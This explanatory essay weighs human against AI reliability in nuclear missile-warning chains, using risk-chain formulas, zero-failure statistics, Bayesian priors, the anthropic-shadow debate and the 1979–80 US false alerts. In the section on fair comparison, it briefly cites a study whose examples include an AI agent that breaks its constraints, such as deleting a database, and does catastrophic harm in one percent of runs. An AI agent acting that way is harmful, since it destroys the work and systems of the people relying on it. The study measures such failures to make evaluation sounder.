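# Comparing the reliability of people and AI systems where a failure would be catastrophic

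## What is being compared, and why a single error rate is not enough

Some catastrophes, such as accidental nuclear war, can happen only after several safeguards fail in turn. A false sensor signal must pass through computers, duty officers, commanders and a head of government before it leads to a launch order, and any of them may stop the process. Governments are now considering how much of this work to give to artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of whether a person or an automated system makes fewer errors at a given step. This is hard to answer, partly because the failure that matters is very rare or has never happened, and partly because people who ask the question often have different comparisons in mind.

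### The dispute

One side argues that people must stay in the process because they have caught false alarms before. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who disbelieved a computer warning of five American missiles in 1983. He saved the world from inadvertent escalation, according to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025). President Vladimir Putin of Russia cited the same story at the Valdai forum in October 2026, saying that any algorithm would have classed the signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory launch, according to *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова* (Мамров, 2026), a report for the Russian news service Vesti. Putin's claim is conjecture, since no modern algorithm was in use in 1983.

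Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, made a more technical case in a January 2025 debate, which Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* covered. Scharre argued that AI systems learn from data, and there is no data set of nuclear wars. A system might therefore perform well for years of peacetime, leading its operators to trust it, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training.

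Others argue that people tire, panic and err more often than machines. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argued in War Room's *Meat Versus Machines* (2024) that the superiority of human intuition is an assumption that needs testing. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, often very crude, and found that the formulas consistently did as well or better. They also cite Daniel Kahneman's three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a predictable environment, repeated practice, and prompt, clear feedback. War rarely meets any of them. In a second essay, on fast conventional warfare, Hill and Gerras add that a stream of urgent decisions overloads and tires people and impairs their judgement. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, accepts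 that AI could reduce human error and bias in a nuclear crisis, but cautions that AI's own limitations could increase the danger subtly and without warning.

Both sides rely on the fact that nuclear crises are rare. Machines therefore have little to train on, and officers have had little practice and almost no feedback, so the scarcity of data is not by itself a reason to prefer either.

The dispute is mainly about how reliable people and machines are at the steps before a launch decision, not about who gives the order. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The United Nations recorded the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that every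 nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. Yet the United States and China had jointly affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and France and the United Kingdom have a similar policy. Scharre's opponent in the debate, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, did not want AI to decide on a launch either. She wanted it to process warning data faster, because an intercontinental missile arrives within half an hour and faster analysis leaves more time for judgement. For now, integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense, according to Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

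### Risk chains and links

A risk chain is the sequence of detections, judgements and actions that must all go wrong before a catastrophe happens. Each step, or link, may be human or automated. American missile warning has both kinds. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how semi-automated sensors detect and track possible launches, human operators interpret the tracks, and decision-makers act on the result.

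The failure rate of a chain is the rate of triggering events multiplied by the chance that each later link fails, given that all the earlier ones did:

F = λ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

This example uses invented numbers for a chain of errors that ends in a mistaken launch. Sensors produce ten false tracks a year (λ = 10). Operators wrongly pass on one in ten of them (p₁ = 0.1). Commanders accept one in 50 of the false warnings that reach them (p₂ = 0.02), and a leader orders a launch in response to one in 20 of the warnings commanders accept (p₃ = 0.05). Multiplying these numbers gives 0.001 mistaken launches a year, or an average of one every thousand years.

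The condition "given that all the earlier ones did" matters a great deal because one link's failure can make the next more likely to fail. If the commanders look at the same misleading display as the operators, whatever deceived the operators will often deceive them too. If p₂ is one in two instead of one in 50, the chain fails once in 40 years, even though no one performs any worse when tested alone. This is called correlated failure, which means that two links fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

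The formula is also relevant to Messmer's question of how much error to tolerate. Scharre argued in the debate that nuclear command and control needs "zero tolerance for failures". No human or automated link meets that standard, but in the example, the chain fails once in a thousand years even though one of its links fails one time in ten. A tolerable failure rate has to be set first for the whole chain and then for each link, based on what the other links can be relied on to stop.

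### Two kinds of error and the trade between them

A warning link can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which reports a danger that is not there, and a miss, which fails to report a real one. A false alarm can lead to a launch in response to an attack that never came, while a miss can let an attack arrive without warning.

Reducing false alarms usually increases misses, and vice versa. Agahi describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to cut false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Any such program needs a threshold of likelihood above which it raises the alarm. A higher threshold screens out more meteors and faulty readings, but also some real missiles. People have thresholds too. An officer ordered to report anything suspicious will raise more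 false alarms and miss fewer real threats than an equally skilled colleague ordered to report only what is certain.

So two links can differ in their error rates without differing in skill. Suppose an officer gives a false alarm on one day in 100 and misses one attack in ten, while a program gives a false alarm on five days in 100 and misses one attack in 20. Neither is better on both measures, but an evaluator can raise the program's threshold until it also gives a false alarm on one day in 100, and then compare the misses. This is harder to do with people because their readiness to raise an alarm shifts with orders, fatigue and the mood of a crisis. However, experimenters can ask people to rate their confidence instead of answering yes or no, and use the ratings to calculate error rates at several thresholds.

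The alternative is to state how bad each kind of error is. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, then over a million days the program would miss 0.05 fewer attacks on average and raise 40,000 more false alarms. The program is preferable only if one miss is worse than 800,000 false alarms. This calculation also takes the harm of a false alarm as fixed, but that harm depends on how reliably the later links stop false alarms.

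### Base rates

The base rate is how often the real danger is present when a link must judge. When it is very low, even an accurate detector's warnings are nearly all false. Suppose again that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false warning on one day in 100. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there will be on average one attack, which the system will probably detect, and about 10,000 false warnings. About one warning in 10,000 will therefore be real.

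A stricter threshold helps less than one might expect. The table below assumes that the system scores each day's signals, and that the scores for attack days and for ordinary days follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is set to match the 99 percent and one-day-in-100 rates above.

| False warnings | Attacks missed | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 100,000 |
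| 1 day in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 120 |

At the strictest setting the system misses one attack in six, and still more than 99 percent of its warnings are false.

This arithmetic weakens the evidence on both sides of the dispute. Over 10,000 days (some 27 years), an officer who dismissed every warning without reading it would dismiss about 100 of them and have a 99 percent chance of never being wrong. A record of correctly dismissed false alarms is thus weak evidence that someone can recognize a real attack, because a person who could not detect one at all would compile the same record. A machine's accuracy score is weak evidence for the same reason, since a worthless program that printed "no attack" every day would be right on 99.9999 percent of days.

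The base rate also changes. If tension between two states raised the daily chance of an attack to one in a thousand, about one in 11 warnings from the same system would be real, and the habit of dismissing warnings, which worked well in peacetime, would become dangerous. Nobody knows the true chance in either situation, and a history without attacks puts only a loose upper limit on it.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

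A fair comparison gives the person and the AI system the same task under the same conditions. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that deciding whether the launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military context that AI may lack. Comparing a program's launch detection with an officer's reading of the whole situation would therefore compare two different tasks. Both those who favor AI and those who favor people tend to be selective about conditions. It would be unfair to compare a program's peacetime record with an officer's performance in a crisis, or a rested officer in a simulator with a program given faulty data.

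An error rate divides failures by exposure, the number of occasions, hours or miles in which a link could have failed. In a chain, exposure can easily mislead. Suppose a program screens 1,000 harmless tracks and wrongly passes on ten, and an officer then examines those ten and wrongly passes on two. The program's error rate is 1 percent and the officer's is 20 percent, but the officer saw only the tracks the program had misjudged. A fair test would give both of them all 1,000.

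Failure must be defined the same way for people and AI systems, and the definition must take account of severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting mistake the same as the deletion of a database. They score safety as one minus the product of the probability that an AI agent breaks a constraint and the expected severity when it does. They deliberately keep this score out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining one percent would otherwise score well. Aviation regulators avoid the problem by setting a target for catastrophic failures alone, of one per billion flight hours.

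The spread of errors across tasks also matters. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging over the tasks. If two agents are each right 90 percent of the time, one that always fails on the same tenth of the tasks scores 1, while one that fails at random on a tenth of its attempts at every task scores 0.64. The designers of a chain can add checks for the tasks the consistent agent fails, provided they have found them. Trying again may correct the erratic agent's errors but will never correct the consistent agent's. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

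Finally, the machine must be compared against a benchmark, which here means the error rate of a stated group of people. According to an article from the Stanley Center, a policy organisation, another officer in Petrov's place might very well have trusted the warning system and reported an attack. "Human performance" could refer to the best officer, the average one, or whoever is on shift at four in the morning. If half the officers err one time in 100 and the other half one time in five, their average is a little over one in ten. A program that errs one time in 20 beats that average but still errs five times as often as the better half. For decisions about a real warning centre, the natural benchmark is the error rate of the people who would staff it, with each group weighted by its share of the staffing.

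### Three questions that people run together

Meehl's comparisons address whether a machine alone errs less than a person alone, which is also the question that Putin's remark about algorithms presupposes. This question is the simplest to test, but it is the furthest from current practice in missile warning, where people work with machines.

A separate question is whether a person with a machine errs less than a person alone. Combining the two does not guarantee better performance, because the person may stop contributing. Hill and Gerras set out the usual argument that people and machines must do better together than either does alone because they have different strengths. They also quote an intelligence officer who used Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting bombing targets, and who spent about 20 seconds on each target and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". The tendency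 to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong is called automation bias. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also fear that AI will bury leaders in information during a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots. Mineiro, by contrast, expects faster analysis to leave people more time to think. Testing the machine by itself cannot settle these predictions, because they concern how people behave when they use it.

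A comparison should also consider whether the whole chain fails less often with a given link than without it. This matters because, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues, a human in the loop guarantees little if that human relies on assessments AI produced upstream. An article in War on the Rocks also warns that errors can spread undetected through a complex system whether or not people remain in it.

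The invented chain from earlier shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a filter removes nine in ten of the false tracks, so that λ falls from ten a year to one. If nothing else changes, the chain fails once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000. But suppose that operators, knowing the tracks have been filtered, now pass on half of the false ones that reach them, and that commanders accept one in ten instead of one in 50. The rate becomes 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0025 a year, or one mistaken launch in 400 years. The chain then fails more often than it did without the filter, even though the filter still removes nine in ten false tracks. If the filter had instead given the same people more time and made them more careful, the failure rate would have fallen more than tenfold.

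An extra check meant to stop false alarms can also increase misses. If each of three links in a chain independently passes on a real warning nine times in ten, the warning gets through 73 percent of the time. Adding a fourth such link as a check lowers that to 66 percent.

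## What a record without failures can prove

Most safeguards against a catastrophe have never failed in the way that matters, so anyone estimating their error rates must work from a record of zero failures. Such a record puts an upper limit on the error rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. The limit depends mainly on how much exposure the record covers.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a link fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

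(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about one failure in 1,000 trials.

The approximation is poor for short records. After one trial without a failure, it gives an impossible limit of 300 percent. The exact limit after n such trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

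| Trials without failure | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300% | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |

The 95 percent figure means that a link with a failure rate above the limit would have failed at least once in a record of this length at least 95 percent of the time. It does not necessarily mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies below the limit. The limit is also not an estimate of the true rate, because a perfect link and a link that fails once in 5,000 trials could both easily produce 3,000 clean trials, and the rule would give them the same limit.

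### How many miles a driverless car must cover

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered roughly that distance. At 50 percent confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

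It takes far fewer miles to put an upper limit on the rate of more frequent failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. A modest record can therefore provide useful evidence about minor failures but almost none about catastrophic ones.

Proving that one link is better than another is harder still. A fleet could in principle show that its death rate was 20 percent below the human one by driving 344 million miles without a death. But a car that really is 20 percent safer than people still kills someone every 115 million miles on average, and has only a 5 percent chance of a clean record that long. A realistic test must therefore expect deaths on both sides and ask whether the difference between them is larger than chance would produce. If h is the human rate and λ the machine's, the number of miles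 needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the machine better to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. For self-driving cars that are 20 percent safer than human drivers, the test needs 11 billion miles. Over that distance, people would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about ten, so a gap of 25 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After 5 billion miles, the gap would be only 11 deaths, and the test would miss the improvement half the time. For cars that are 5 percent safer, the test needs 215 billion miles.

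Kalra and Paddock point out that even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats the human rate as exactly known. That rate changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicle design.

### Failure rates of one in a billion hours

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). The target is therefore less extravagant than it sounds, but it is difficult to show that a system meets it.

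*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. A tester with one copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

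Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can also take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take some 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

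Redundancy does not solve the problem either. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs are independent.

Butler and Finelli do allow an exception that matters for warning systems, which is that a system needs fewer tests if it rarely has to judge an input. Testing is expected to take 1.14 million years for a system that judges ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that judges a single input a day, provided that each test lasts only a tenth of a second. An AI model that assessed one suspected launch a day could therefore be tested on thousands of years' worth of cases fairly quickly, but somebody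 would have to supply the cases and the right answers. Revisiting that paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but note that the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are correct are then open to doubt. This doubt is severe for missile warning, given the lack of data on real attacks.

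Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for aircraft.

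One practical response is to design systems that don't depend on a single part being so reliable. British nuclear guidelines from 1993 required designers to assume that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. Yet the reliability required of single systems has since risen. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of one proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier plant.

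### The same limit for people

The rule of three applies to people as well as software. An officer who stands 200 watches a year for 20 years without a serious error has 4,000 clean watches, which puts an upper limit of about one in 1,300 on the error rate. To support a claim that officers fail less than once in a million watches, a service would need 3 million clean watches, or 750 such careers. Even then the claim would hold only for the average officer, because people differ from one another more than copies of a program do. Copies, however, all share any fault in the program.

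Human error rates are well known where people fail often. The benchmark for driving is precise because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and more than 32,000 people died on the roads in 2013. There is no comparable figure for the officers and leaders in a nuclear warning chain. The world has gone 77 years without an accidental nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If every year carried the same risk, the 95 percent upper limit on that risk would be just under 4 percent a year. The record is therefore compatible with both near-perfect safety and a good chance of disaster within a generation. It also covers the whole chain, so it can't show how reliable the people or the machines are separately.

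The record is even weaker evidence about misses. No warning system has faced a real nuclear missile attack, so there have been no trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 100 percent for both officers and computers. The only direct evidence comes from exercises and tests with simulated attacks, which are informative only to the extent that a real attack would resemble them.

### What the starting belief contributes

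A decision-maker usually wants a single probability of failure instead of a limit. Bayesian statistics provides one by starting with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and revising it using the record. If the prior is uniform, meaning it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n trials without a failure the plausibility of each rate p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average rate is 1/(n + 2). After ten such trials, the estimated chance of failure on the next one is 1 in 12. With no trials at all, as in the case of misses, the estimate is 1 in 2, which is the average of the prior.

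The answer depends on the starting belief. The table compares the uniform prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to failure rates close to 0 or 1, and the prior of an expert who expects one failure in 1,000 trials and is about as confident as if they had observed 1,000 trials.

| Clean trials | Uniform prior | Weighted towards 0 and 1 | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
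| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,002 | 1 in 200,002 | 1 in 101,000 |

After ten trials the answers differ more than eightyfold, almost entirely because of the priors. After 100,000 they still differ by a factor of two. More trials without a failure would not remove that difference, because they cannot show how likely the very lowest failure rates were to begin with.

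Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to running time. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. To believe that a system will probably last a billion hours, this observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer must already put that chance at 46 percent, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

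Experts can rarely justify a complete prior. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials, but no view about how high the failure rate is if that belief is wrong. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of the belief that the expert can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) develop this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, on the grounds that experts can seldom be certain of a claim about reliability.

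Suppose the engineer wants 95 percent confidence in a weaker claim, that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. The least favourable prior puts the good 90 percent at exactly one failure in 10,000 and the bad 10 percent just above one in 1,000, where it is hardest to detect. Even so, about 830 clean trials are enough, compared with the 3,000 that the rule of three requires. If the engineer is only 50 percent sure at the start, the method requires about 3,270, more than the rule of three, so a weak belief treated this cautiously does not help.

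Before any testing, even a small doubt about a system's reliability matters a great deal. If an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials, there is a one percent chance that it fails more often. In the worst case, it would then fail every time, so the overall chance of failure on the next trial could be as high as about one in 100.

Safety engineers still argue over which way of reasoning suits driverless cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a mailing-list discussion, quotes a December 2025 message in which Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is mileage. But no one builds a car without other evidence of its safety, so he and his colleagues prefer to ask how much driving adds to the confidence that developers can justify beforehand. He adds that the simple calculation remains useful because people still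 claim great safety on far too little evidence.

### When the record stops applying

All of these calculations assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. Tests of AI systems can easily violate independence. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 100 tasks, runs each one 30 times, and sees no failures. Treating this as 3,000 trials gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. But if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repetitions add no information, so the effective number of trials is 100 and the limit is 3 percent.

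A clean record may also not apply when conditions change. Imagine a warning centre with 10,000 clean days, 20 of them during crises. The overall limit is 3 in 10,000 per day. But if people or programs behave differently in a crisis, only those 20 days are relevant to the next crisis, and the limit based on them is 14 percent per day. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about software, whose reliability always depends on its environment. They knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from measurements made in another.

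Some newer tests of AI agents check for this kind of fragility. Rabanser and colleagues rerun tasks with reworded instructions, reordered data fields, or simulated faults in the agent's tools, then divide the new success rate by the original one. A large drop would suggest that a clean record depends on details of the test, while a small drop is reassuring only about the changes the testers made.

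Most repairs improve a program, but a bad one can introduce a fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers can be confident in a repair only after running the repaired program for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair was as likely to do harm as good. As in the earlier example, a one percent doubt can matter a great deal. If engineers are 99 percent sure that an update to a missile-warning program changed nothing important, the remaining one percent may outweigh years of perfect operation.

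Developers often replace AI models within months. If a centre switched to a new model every six months and the model judged one case a day, each version would accumulate only about 180 trials. Even with no failures, that would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about one in 60. The old record would still be some evidence if the new model resembled its predecessor, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity between programs. Human crews change too. A new crew inherits the old one's procedures and training, and perhaps some of its habits, but its members have their own error rates. Even an officer who stays for years may get better with experience or worse through boredom.

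### Catastrophes that leave no one to count them

A record can contain a failure only if someone survives to write it down. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that history therefore makes the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are. In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in some past period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that humanity exists today, the chance that the catastrophe happened is

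PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a giant volcanic eruption with a 50 percent chance of occurring in a million years and a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors. People alive afterwards would have only a 9 percent chance of finding such an eruption in their past, so the true probability is 5.5 times higher. This ratio grows without limit as Q, the chance of leaving survivors, approaches zero. They conclude that people should place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly have killed everyone. They apply the argument mainly to natural hazards such as asteroid impacts. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had also argued that four billion years of life on Earth do not show such events to be rare, and they looked for an upper bound on the events' frequency that did not depend on that survival.

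If the argument were applied to nuclear war, decades without one would be almost no evidence that the officers in charge of the weapons had been careful. However careless they had been, anyone looking back would find no war that killed everyone, because such a war would have left no one to look back. The effect would be weaker for a war that left survivors able to record it.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument. Survivors do tend to have fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out. In his model, each of n generations faces an eruption with probability p, and life survives each eruption with a known probability q. The chance of seeing k eruptions, none of them fatal, is proportional to

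pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last factor does not contain p, so it has no effect on how values of p compare. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, so the observed frequency estimates the eruption rate as well as it would estimate the coin's bias. Ćirković and colleagues use essentially the same expression in a more general version of their model. Their 9 percent is the chance that survivors have an eruption in their past, and it is misleading only if it is read as the eruption rate.

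The opposing intuition comes from cases like a study of ten people aged 100 who all eat a Mediterranean diet. The fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who had already reached 100. But if the researcher had randomly picked ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for it. Thomas thinks humanity's position is closer to the second case, since nobody selected the Earth for having survived.

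*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. Anyone who thought survival gave no information about which gun the player had picked would be willing to switch guns for a second round. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a one in 1,000 chance.

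Some disagreement remains about how observers should reason from their own existence. In an online discussion started by *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a participant named Trammell considered a yearly extinction risk that was equally likely to be one in two or one in ten. Under both leading theories of such reasoning, someone who reached the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 36 percent. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, showed that the theories give slightly different answers, 38.5 and 35.7 percent, if there is a second inhabited planet, but doubted that any sizeable anthropic shadow exists. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) defends the effect and estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100.

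Thomas has the stronger argument, since a survivor who ignored the evidence of having survived would choose badly in Crisford's game. His model treats the chance of surviving each event as known, whereas the chance that people in a warning chain will stop a false alarm is in dispute. But the same reasoning applies to that chance. If people have stopped every false alarm that would otherwise have led to war, this is evidence of their reliability, even if a failure would have left no one to report it. Each such alarm counts as one trial, however, so there are far fewer trials than days or watches. If there had been five such alarms and people had stopped them all, the upper limit on the chance of failing at the next would be 45 percent.

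## Records of false missile warnings

The most detailed public record of false alarms in a nuclear warning system comes from the United States. In June 1980, after computers had twice in a week reported Soviet missiles that did not exist, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives the number of times that officers had formally evaluated a warning since January 1979. These counts make it possible to calculate an upper limit on an error rate, although it is not obvious which evaluations should count as trials.

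### Three levels of conference

American satellites detected the heat of a missile's rocket motor, and within minutes ground radars tracked the missile itself. Four command posts evaluated the data: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and an alternate centre in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts.

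When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. It ended once NORAD's commander had judged whether there was a threat to North America. If there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began precautions to help American forces survive an attack. The last level was a missile attack conference, which included the president.

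| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officers thus evaluated a possible threat about twice a week. Hart and Goldwater explain that natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a missile's heat, and that the sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. Changes to the sensors' position or settings also led to routine conferences.

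Two of the four threat assessments began with real objects. In October 1979, a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) places the reported launch off the coast of Oregon. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one missile's projected impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a conference call, which ended after five minutes, once they had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. William Odom, a White House military aide who listened to the call, wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the officers might have avoided it but were prudent to convene it.

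The other two threat assessments, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, began with errors inside the warning system. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists a fifth on 6 June 1980 in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). However, a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm stayed below the level of a threat assessment.

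### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display, and the computers automatically passed the warning to other command centres. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter on what followed. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began alert procedures, and the Pentagon centre convened a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected none.

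Brown reported that the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to an Air Force history note, *November 9, 1979*, NORAD assessed that no attack was under way eight minutes after the test data appeared.

The initial cause is less clear. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow moved into the live display. The popular account, which Wright (2015) repeats in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls this a distortion. Nobody could later reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. But people had earlier exposed the live system to this risk by refusing,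 for lack of funds, NORAD's request for a separate computer for such tests.

People also overreacted to the warning. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. An aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown conceded mistakes in launching the aircraft. He also reported that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, which contradicts Wright's statement that bomber crews went to their planes.

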